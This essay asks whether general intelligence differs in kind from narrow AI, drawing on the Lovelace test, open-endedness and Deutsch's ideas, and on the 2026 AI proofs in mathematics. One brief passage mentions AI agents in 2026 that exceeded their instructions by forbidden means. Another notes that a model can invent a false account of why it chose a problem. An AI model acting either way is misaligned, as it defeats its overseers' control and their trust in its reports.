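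In her view, someone who tries to originate something challenges what other people expect while remaining intelligible to them. A toddler's spontaneous dance may be new, but the toddler has not originated anything unless the dance has some future, for instance because other people take it up. She also distinguishes operational autonomy, which a pupil who has mastered long division has, from creative autonomy, which requires the ability to question and change the rules. She thinks AlphaGo's move 37 needed only operational autonomy. It made experts reconsider their understanding of Go, but it was a legal move, and AlphaGo was not trying to challenge anyone's understanding.

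A random-number generator and a chess engine both fail this test, but a scientist can pass it. When Albert Einstein gave up the assumption that all observers share the same time, he broke a rule that other physicists took for granted, and he explained why in terms they could follow.

Requiring an idea to have a future is a weakness, though. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored them until 1900, 16 years after his death. Nothing that happened in 1900 could have changed how he thought. If he originated genetics only then, origination depends partly on other biologists, and we can't infer from it what kind of computation went on in his head.

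Delacroix avoids part of this problem by adding that the effort doesn't have to succeed. But then we need a way to tell whether a program is making the effort, and its outputs may not be enough to show that. It is also hard to say which rules a thinker has to question. AlphaGo kept to the rules of Go while breaking with habits that experts had followed for generations, much as Einstein kept to the rules of mathematics while breaking with his colleagues' habits.

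### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), proposed a test that does not depend on judging a program's efforts. They objected that the Turing test encourages programmers to build programs that trick the judges. In their own test, a program passes if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some output.
2. The output comes from processes that the program can repeat, and not from a hardware fault.
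3. Neither the designer, nor anyone else with the designer's knowledge and resources, can explain how the program produced it.

An output can be unexpected without showing intelligence. Lifeboat Foundation's *Machines with Minds?* points out that the test is whether the programmer can explain the output afterward. Samuel did not foresee the weights his checkers program would learn, but he could explain exactly how it had arrived at them.

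A random-number generator fails the test because its designer can explain how each click of the detector becomes a letter, even though nobody can predict the clicks. A classic chess engine also fails. Whether a neural network that plays chess passes depends on what we accept as an explanation. Its developers can list every multiplication that led to a move, but they may have no shorter account of why the network preferred it. If the list counts as an explanation, no deterministic program can ever pass, even though an AGI could be deterministic. A scientist would fail too, given a sufficiently detailed record of her brain. If we require a shorter account, a network that can only find tumours might pass.

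A program could stop passing the Lovelace Test because researchers had worked out what its weights do, even though its computation had not changed. The test depends on what designers understand, so a difference in results need not reflect a difference in computation.

According to R&D World, the computer scientist Mark Riedl raised another objection, that the test has no clear or measurable parameters. In his replacement, Lovelace 2.0, an evaluator sets specific constraints and does not have to decide whether the result is surprising. She might ask for a story without dialogue about a lighthouse keeper who is afraid of the sea. This test is much easier to apply, but it measures how many different requests a program can satisfy, which is again a matter of degree.

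### Novel and learnable

Random noise is always new in a sense, but there is nothing to learn from it. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, turned a similar idea into a definition. A system produces a series of artifacts, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which could be aircraft designs or scientific theories. An observer who has seen the artifacts up to time t predicts the one that will appear at a later time T. The loss, ℓ(t, T), measures how wrong the prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is its expected value. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

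- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later time T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However hard it is to predict one future artifact from what the observer has seen so far, a later one is harder.
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. The more artifacts the observer has seen, the better she can predict the ones still to come.

Novelty and learnability both depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could not learn anything from the designs, and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them. For a student of aerospace engineering, they could be both novel and learnable.

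A television that shows random noise is learnable but not open-ended, because it stops being novel. The observer gradually learns that every picture is equally likely, and from then on no future picture is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching the television to an arbitrary new channel, each channel may be novel, but the system is not learnable because the earlier channels give no clue to the next.

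A random-number generator needs only a very small addition to meet both conditions, novelty and learnability. Suppose each toss of a coin moves a marker one step left or right. The best prediction of the marker's future position is its present one, and the expected loss, measured as squared error, equals the number of tosses in between. An observer who has seen 10 tosses has an expected loss of 20 for the position after toss 30 and 40 for the position after toss 50. Later positions are always harder to predict, so the marker is novel. Once the observer has seen 25 tosses, the expected loss for toss 30 has fallen to 5, so the marker is also learnable.

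Hughes and colleagues could reply that nobody cares where the marker is. In their definition, the observer decides what is interesting by choosing a loss, and a sensible observer would choose to predict something else. That may be true, but then the observer's choice excludes the marker, and the two conditions do not.

A chess engine may be open-ended while it is learning, but not after it stops, because its games then do not keep getting harder to predict. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended during its training, since it kept finding strategies that were new to experts. Players who studied its games did better against it, but later versions could still beat them. Hughes and colleagues also call AlphaGo narrow, because this kind of training cannot by itself lead to discoveries that combine ideas from different fields.

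A scientist can be open-ended for her students only for a limited time, which Hughes and colleagues allow for by giving each system a time horizon. One of their examples is AdA, a program that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible variations, and whose novelty began to level off after about a month of training. A scientist's career may last 40 years, and her students eventually forget some of what she taught them. By this definition, she differs from AdA in how long she stays open-ended and in how many subjects. Citing Deutsch, Hughes and colleagues also think a superhuman intelligence would have to create, refute and refine its own explanations, but they do not include explanations in their two conditions.

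### Coping with what the developer did not foresee

Delacroix suggested reversing Turing's question and asking whether people can surprise computers in a way that matters. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, had made a related shift in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), from unpredictable output to unpredictable input. He wanted to know how well a program copes with situations that neither it nor its developer has met before.

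Chollet distinguishes a skill from the ability to acquire skills. Developers can make a program as skilled as they like at a fixed task by building in more knowledge or giving it more practice, so its skill reveals little about its intelligence. He therefore proposed to measure how efficiently a program learns new tasks. In a simplified form, its intelligence is the average, over many tasks, of

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience).

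Suppose two programs with almost no built-in knowledge learn a new board game equally well, but one needs 100 practice games and the other needs a million. The faster learner's score for that game is about 10,000 times as high.

A random-number generator never improves at anything and scores zero. A chess engine is extremely skilled, but a programmer has to modify it if the rule for moving the knight changes. Elton collected similar failures from older AI systems. One program played Breakout better than people do, but failed when researchers moved the paddle 3% higher. AlphaStar played StarCraft at an above-human level, but developers had to retrain it for each new character and map. A scientist adapts much better. Luis Alvarez won a Nobel Prize for his work on subatomic particles, and in his sixties he helped his geologist son work out that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs.

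The engine's score also depends on what we count as part of it. DeepMind used one learning method to produce programs for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. The finished chess program can't learn shogi, but the software that trained it can, so if we count the training software as part of the engine, the engine has some ability to acquire skills.

Chollet's measure has no threshold at which intelligence begins, and it has little to do with Deutsch's question. According to Elton, Chollet had to limit the tasks to those that people can solve because of the no-free-lunch theorem. The resulting puzzles, known as ARC, rely only on very basic knowledge of things like objects, numbers and simple geometry. Since their designer knows the answers, a program could solve all of them efficiently without ever producing an explanation that was new to people.

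### Explanations that are hard to vary

Deutsch proposes that people create good explanations, meaning explanations that are hard to vary. A page of random letters is easy to vary, since changing a letter makes it no better or worse. A chess engine's output can be very hard to vary. If it finds a forced checkmate in five moves, changing any of them may ruin it. But the moves don't explain anything, and neither do the two numbers that Cole multiplied to get 2⁶⁷ − 1. So a definition of a good explanation has to say what an explanation is, as well as requiring it to be hard to vary.

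Elton tried to make "hard to vary" measurable. He defined a model's internal variability as how much one can change the model without changing its predictions, and suggested measuring it by counting the versions that fit the data equally well. Statisticians call these versions the Rashomon set.

For example, suppose a model is y = a + bx, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 9. If the only measurement is y = 5 when x = 1, six versions fit, from a = 0 and b = 5 to a = 5 and b = 0. A second measurement, y = 8 when x = 2, leaves only y = 2 + 3x. If we add a term, cx², with c in the same range, y = 4 + x² also fits both measurements, so the more flexible model is easier to vary while still fitting the data.

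How hard an explanation is to vary depends on which alternatives we count. Elton recognises that we have to restrict them, since with enough changes any explanation can become any other. But if we restrict them to "Demeter did it", only one version is left and the myth looks impossible to vary. Counting versions of a neural network causes a different problem. If a layer has ten neurons, we can rearrange them, along with their connections, in more than 3.6 million ways without changing any output. Those rearrangements have nothing to do with whether the network has found a good explanation.

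Elton's other measure, external variability, is how much a model must change to fit new data. He suggested measuring this by the length of the shortest program that turns the old model into one that fits. No program can calculate this length in every case, so he proposed approximating it. The measure gives a sensible result for the seasons in Australia, because the theory of the tilted axis already accounts for them, while the Greek myth needs an extra sentence to explain them.

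Elton's external measure works less well for Mars, where the seasons are almost twice as long as ours. An astronomer can explain them by changing a few numbers, such as the tilt and the length of the year, but a storyteller can also adapt the myth by changing a few words to make Demeter sad for longer. Deutsch considers the myth a bad explanation because it adapts so easily, whereas Elton's measure counts the small size of the change in its favour.

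Elton also puts explanations and predictive models in one class, although he thinks they differ in an important way. A model could therefore do well on both measures without explaining anything. Nobody has yet turned Deutsch's criterion into a test that a programmer could use.

Elton argues for something close to a difference in kind. He thinks the brain learns in two ways. It gradually fits a flexible model to sensory data, much as a neural network does, and it also guesses at explanations and rejects them outright when they fail. He claims that fitting alone can't produce explanations that are hard to vary. As evidence, he mentions questions such as what would happen if someone poured bleach into a car's fuel tank. Few people have seen this, so they need some understanding of engines and bleach to answer.

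When he wrote in 2020, the language model GPT-2 was very bad at such questions, and GPT-3 was much better but still made mistakes. This counts slightly against him, because GPT-3 was mainly a larger version of GPT-2 with more training data, and OpenAI had not added a second way of learning. The evidence is weak either way, since a model's training data may have included a similar case.

### Kind or degree?

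| What intelligence adds | Random-number generator | Chess engine | Scientist | Kind or degree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a known goal by unpredictable steps | No | Yes, in one game | Often, but less reliably | Degree |
| Challenging rules in a way others can follow | No | No | Yes | Possibly kind |
| Outputs that the designer can't explain | No | Depends on what counts as an explanation | Yes, for now | Neither, because it depends on the designer |
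| Outputs that stay novel and learnable | No, but yes if it moves a marker | Only while it is learning | Yes, for a time | Degree |
| Learning unforeseen tasks efficiently | No | No, unless it includes its training software | Yes | Degree |
| Creating explanations that are hard to vary | No | No | Yes | Possibly kind |

The two proposals that might mark a difference in kind both involve judging and changing ideas. Samuel's checkers program could replace the features it used but not the rule for replacing them. A programmer could add a second rule that changes the first, then a third that changes the second, each making the program slightly more flexible. This looks like a difference of degree, unless the program can eventually revise any of its standards, including those it uses to judge the revisions, which would be the sort of jump Deutsch describes.

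Any ordinary computer can overwrite any part of its own program, and a random-number generator could choose the changes, but almost all of them would make the program worse. A scientist can often tell which changes to her ideas are improvements, even when they affect how she judges ideas. If general intelligence differs in kind from narrow programs, the difference is probably in this ability. Nobody knows whether it requires a new class of algorithm or only a much better version of the trained evaluators that developers already use.

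Neither proposal requires the results to be unpredictable. In 1858, Alfred Russel Wallace sent Charles Darwin an essay that explained how species evolve by natural selection. Darwin had worked out the same explanation about twenty years earlier but hadn't published it, so he could have written down Wallace's conclusion in advance. Wallace still created an explanation that was new to him, and doing so took as much intelligence as if Darwin had never thought of it.

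## Have AI systems created knowledge that their makers did not put in?

Wallace's theory of evolution was new to him even though Darwin already had it. It is often hard to tell where an AI system's idea came from, because developers train language models on much of what people have written. Deutsch thinks people put in whatever knowledge such programs seem to produce.

If ordinary training can produce a program that creates new explanations, he is wrong, and engineers do not need to discover a different kind of program. Even if he is right that the programs of 2026 cannot do this, the question stays open, because that ability might require a new kind of program or just more training.

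New answers to questions that people set are different from new explanations, and from new problems that a system chose for itself. A program could find many answers without explaining anything, as a calculator does.

### Deutsch's two examples

Deutsch dismissed the discovery of antibiotics by AI as matching chemical properties with bacteria. He did not name a drug, but a well-known case fits his description. In 2020, researchers at MIT trained a neural network on data showing which of more than 2,300 molecules stopped bacteria from growing. The network then picked out a former candidate for a diabetes drug, now called halicin, which turned out to kill many kinds of bacteria. The training data did not identify halicin as an antibiotic, so the answer was new. But the network only gave each molecule a score, and the researchers needed experiments to find out how halicin works.

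Deutsch gave his other example when Patel asked him about a program that learns from financial history and makes its owner a trillion dollars on the stock market. He compared the program to the paperclip. The paperclip's inventor may make a fortune, but the value comes from the inventor's idea, not the bent wire. Similarly, someone who builds a machine to find complicated trades profits from her own idea of how to look for them.

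Patel objected that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, started as an almost blank network, so the owner of a trading program might likewise supply little more than data. Deutsch agreed that this can work in chess but said it can't work in the economy, where most value comes from new knowledge. His example was the smartphone, which someone thought of when most people expected it to fail. He said an AGI could have had that idea but no AI could.

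The paperclip example shows who deserves the credit, but not where the knowledge was. The inventor of the metal detector deserves some credit for every coin that people find with it, but she did not know where the coins were. Supplying a method is different from supplying everything the method finds, so it is more useful to ask whether anyone supplied the particular idea that a result depends on.

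Deutsch also told TNO that an AI may find new implications of the knowledge people have given it, but cannot create anything new. Mathematics is a good test of this distinction because every theorem is an implication of axioms people already have. Fermat's Last Theorem is such an implication, yet hardly anyone would say that Wiles created nothing new when he proved it.

### New answers

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is an evolutionary algorithm in which language models, rather than random mutations, suggest changes to a program. One of its results was a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method taught in school takes 64 multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Treating each 4 × 4 matrix as four 2 × 2 blocks and using his method twice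 takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method multiplies 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48.

DeepMind's researchers supplied the problem, the test and a starting program, but nobody put in the new method. Anyone can check it by multiplying out the algebra, although the method does not explain why 48 multiplications are enough.

A seemingly new answer from a language model may already be in print. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing papers with the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public list of Erdős's problems, had marked these problems as open because he did not know of those papers.

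#### Erdős's problems

The research organisation Epoch AI designed a test that avoids this difficulty, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom chose 68 problems that he considered significant and difficult, and that nobody had solved by August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt and no internet access. To succeed, it had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for proofs that software can check step by step.

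GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that was not yet on sale, solved two of the 68 problems, while four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with a larger budget, and it solved three more. All these attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

Problem 1 on Bloom's list, which Astra disproved in two of four attempts, is about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra's disproof means that no fraction, however small, works for every set.

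The models could not have memorised these solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026, updated 29 October) gives June 2026 as the latest training data cutoff for any tested model, and nobody had solved the problems by then. The models could still use other people's techniques, because they had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. Epoch AI also published the program that ran the test, so outsiders can see what help the models got.

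A score of two out of 68 is low, but Bloom had chosen problems that would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Seventeen of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, many with the help of a much larger release from OpenAI.

#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

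Outsiders had checked only part of this. A Lean proof accompanied 42% of the results, but as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the statements in Lean matched the original problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that an advisory group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI had confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed them.

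Even if every proof is correct, outsiders cannot tell how much help the model had. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but a prompt can contain a decisive hint, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model to repeat the results. Epoch AI's five solutions are therefore better evidence against Deutsch than OpenAI's hundreds.

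A Lean proof also may not match the argument in the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the smooth motion of a fluid in three dimensions can break down. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that they did not correspond. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two proofs.

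The most famous example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude in November. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs. It could be wrong only if all of those programs had undetected errors. Because Alpöge contributed to the proof, it is not entirely the model's work.

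Deutsch's claim is therefore wrong about answers. People supplied the questions, the tools and a lot of mathematics, but nobody supplied the answers in the cases that outsiders can inspect. He could accept this and still say that no AI has shown the ability he cares about, which is creating explanations.

### New explanations

A proof can show that something is true without making clear why. Deutsch gave an example from his own field on Sana's podcast *Strange Loop*. He said he could go through Grover's algorithm, a search method for quantum computers, line by line and prove that it works, but he had no intuition of why it does.

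Mathematicians have had the same trouble with several of the AI proofs. *FT* (2026), a 72news.ru article relaying a Financial Times report, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in geometry. Kim said the proof would spare him some technical difficulties in his own work, but he did not know whether anyone understood it.

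In a similar case in physics, OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics. "Existence" here means that mathematicians can construct the theory by valid steps, which physicists had assumed for decades. A committee under the physicist David Gross confirmed the result in November. But Head Topics' *OpenAI’s ‘shepherds’ affirm blockbuster physics result* reports that the committee's members admitted they did not deeply understand how the proof works and had used Astra to help them make sense of the Lean code.

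An explanation that nobody understands yet might still be an explanation. A student who understands a proof can say what would happen without one of its assumptions, while a student who has only memorised it usually cannot. Mathematicians could question a model in the same way, because a correct proof alone does not show whether the model understood it or only memorised it.

#### Old ideas in new combinations

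When mathematicians examine an AI proof closely, they often find ideas that other people had already published. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by Astra, including one about groups. A group is a set of objects, such as the rotations of a cube, with a fixed rule for combining them. Mathematicians had long wondered whether simpler groups can approximate every group in a particular way, and Astra's paper established that they cannot approximate at least one. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned at first. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, he and his colleagues then found that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, nevertheless called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

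Another of the ten results concerned how tightly balls can fit into a box in 1,000 or more dimensions. Its proof depended on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016, but OpenAI's paper presented the argument as the model's own. Miller called this research misconduct. OpenAI said it took responsibility for the results and would update the paper.

People also disputed where the idea for the Navier–Stokes proof came from. The proof used an approach called forcing, which the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on the problem with Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reported that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied the rumours about the proof's origins. He said the company's model had independently solved a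 related problem, about the Euler equations, using an entirely different method.

Deutsch is clearly right that a person had supplied the decisive argument in the packing proof. The proof about groups is different, because nobody had put the two ideas together. Scientific American attributed the result to superhuman patience in assembling puzzle pieces rather than to a profound intellectual leap. But people also create explanations by assembling pieces. Darwin took the idea of a struggle for food from Thomas Malthus's essay on population, and knew from animal breeders what selection can do. His explanation of how species arise was new because nobody else except Wallace had seen that these ideas belonged together.

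#### An idea that others could use

The best evidence of a new explanation comes from a problem about distances. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a square with sides of 1 give four such pairs, and four points at the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side of 1 give five. Erdős conjectured a limit on how fast this number can grow as n increases. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that one of the company's models disproved the conjecture in May 2026.

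Quanta Magazine reported that the disproof used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Related techniques solved other important problems within days, whereas the factors that Cole found for 2⁶⁷ − 1 are no help with any other number. A technique that works on several problems is at least part of an explanation, because it captures something they have in common.

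The disproof is also short enough to read, at 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, although the Lean version runs to 1.2 million lines. According to Epoch AI, the Lean version is longer mainly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that was missing from Lean's library and had to be derived from first principles. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof may therefore contain a fairly compact argument.

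Whether mathematicians find new structure in Alpöge's proof matters for Deutsch's claim. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that solving them will take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If mathematicians find either in Alpöge's proof, and the records show that Claude introduced it, it will be very hard to argue that people put it there. The number theorist Ana Caraiani, however, called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built. That is also true of everything mathematicians prove, so it doesn't show that the proof contains no new structure of its own.

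Experts have made more progress with the weaker result that OpenAI published in October. The Riemann hypothesis is that certain complex numbers at which a function called zeta equals zero all have a real (non-imaginary) part of exactly 1/2. One of OpenAI's manuscripts claims only that the real part is never above 7/8, and another gives the weaker bound of 11/12. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, and quoted one who called the implications "staggering". According to kwnorton, in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, the mathematician Alexander Dunn believed that the argument for 11/12 was correct. The argument drew on techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed, and people had edited the manuscript to make it easier to read.

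By the end of November 2026, AI systems had probably contributed at least a few new explanatory ideas to mathematics, mostly by connecting things that people already knew. They did this by learning from text and practising on problems with checkable answers, ordinary methods that Deutsch expects to fail.

He could still reasonably reply that all of these explanations are in mathematics, where software can check every step of an argument. On *Strange Loop*, he contrasted mental arithmetic, which has a well-defined objective, with gardening, where the gardener works out what the garden should be while gardening. Proving a given statement in Lean is closer to arithmetic in this respect, though it takes far more ingenuity. Understanding AI also suggested that the ability to solve such problems might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so models could settle the hardest conjectures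 and still struggle to plan a wedding. None of these proofs explains anything in nature that physicists had no theory for, and dark matter remains unexplained.

### New problems

People chose nearly all the problems in these examples. Bloom selected the 68 problems, OpenAI gave its model the 4,000, and mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. Deutsch told TNO that an AGI must be able to provide "answers to questions we didn't even know to ask".

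In the 1980s, the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that made conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. It compared numerical properties of the graphs in its memory and suggested inequalities that held for all of them. Several well-known mathematicians worked on its conjectures, including Paul Erdős. But Fajtlowicz had chosen the properties and the rules for discarding dull conjectures. Graffiti could not reject those properties as the wrong ones to compare, or switch to another subject such as prime numbers.

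Discovering a goal is also different from choosing one. Someone who starts an unfamiliar video game without instructions has to discover what counts as winning. A program that can do this is more flexible than one that has to be told, but the goal it discovers was still chosen by the game's designer.

Scientists often change the problem they are working on. In 1895, Wilhelm Röntgen was experimenting with electrical discharges in a glass tube when he noticed a screen glowing some distance away, although he had covered the tube with black cardboard. He put his original work aside and spent weeks studying the glow, which led him to X-rays. A program that developers reward only for finishing the original experiment would earn no reward for investigating the screen. They could add a reward for following up surprises, but most laboratory surprises come from faulty equipment, and Röntgen had to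 judge that this one was worth his time.

Deutsch connects this freedom with disobedience. He told TNO that an AI must do what its programmers want, whereas people, especially creative people, are fundamentally disobedient. The AI agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026 were disobedient in his sense only if they rejected the goals people had given them. They may have only pursued those goals by forbidden means, like a chess player who cheats to win rather than leaving the game to compose a song.

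A clear case of a program choosing its own problem would need records showing that nobody had suggested the problem and that the program had turned down others for reasons it could give. The problem would also have to prove worth solving by standards that the developers had not written into the program's training. A company could test this by giving a model a large budget and no assignment. The model's choices would still reflect what it had learned from people, but a young scientist's choices do too.

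### What would convince Deutsch?

In September 2025, Altman put a test to Deutsch in which an imagined GPT-8 would solve quantum gravity and explain how and why it had done so. To pass, the model would have to choose the problem, solve it and explain the solution. Asked whether such a model would be an AGI, Deutsch replied "I think it would, yes", according to SlashGear.

This looks like a concession, because Deutsch had argued for years that no test of a program's outputs can define general intelligence. His reason, quoted in The Decoder, was that people know other people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and for him that story is mainly about how they chose their motivations. By this standard, the theory of quantum gravity would not be enough on its own, because the model's reasons for wanting it also matter.

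The best way to reconcile Deutsch's two positions is to distinguish evidence that a program is an AGI from a definition of AGI. A hunter can infer from tracks in the snow that a bear has passed, but a bear is not just something that leaves such tracks, and an engineer who set out to make them would end up with carved boots. Similarly, a program could persuade Deutsch that it was an AGI by solving quantum gravity and giving a convincing history of how it did so, but he would not expect engineers to produce an AGI by training a program to tell convincing histories.

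On *Strange Loop*, Deutsch set what seems to be a stricter condition. Joel Hellermark, the founder of the AI company Sana, asked him what would be a sign of progress towards AGI. Deutsch answered that it would be a book or paper, rather than anything in the machine, that explained what characterises general intelligence and why a program with that property would be generally intelligent. He also said that language models help him write perhaps twice as fast, and that they are going in a great direction, but one almost the opposite of AGI.

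The two answers are consistent if engineers need the theory to build an AGI and the story would persuade Deutsch that they had succeeded. But they conflict if ordinary training produces Altman's GPT-8 before anyone works out the theory. Deutsch would then have to accept that people had built an AGI without understanding how, which he has compared to expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly. This outcome is not absurd, since evolution produced general intelligence without a theory.

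A language model can also easily invent a plausible story about why it became fascinated by quantum gravity, even if a user had assigned it the problem a minute earlier. To check the story, people would need the original instructions and a full record of the work. Leech and colleagues noted that OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts for only the ten proofs that came with prompts, and that it wrongly called these summaries "reasoning traces". If OpenAI released no more than that with GPT-8's theory of quantum gravity, physicists could still test the theory, but nobody outside the company could tell whether the model had chosen the problem itself.
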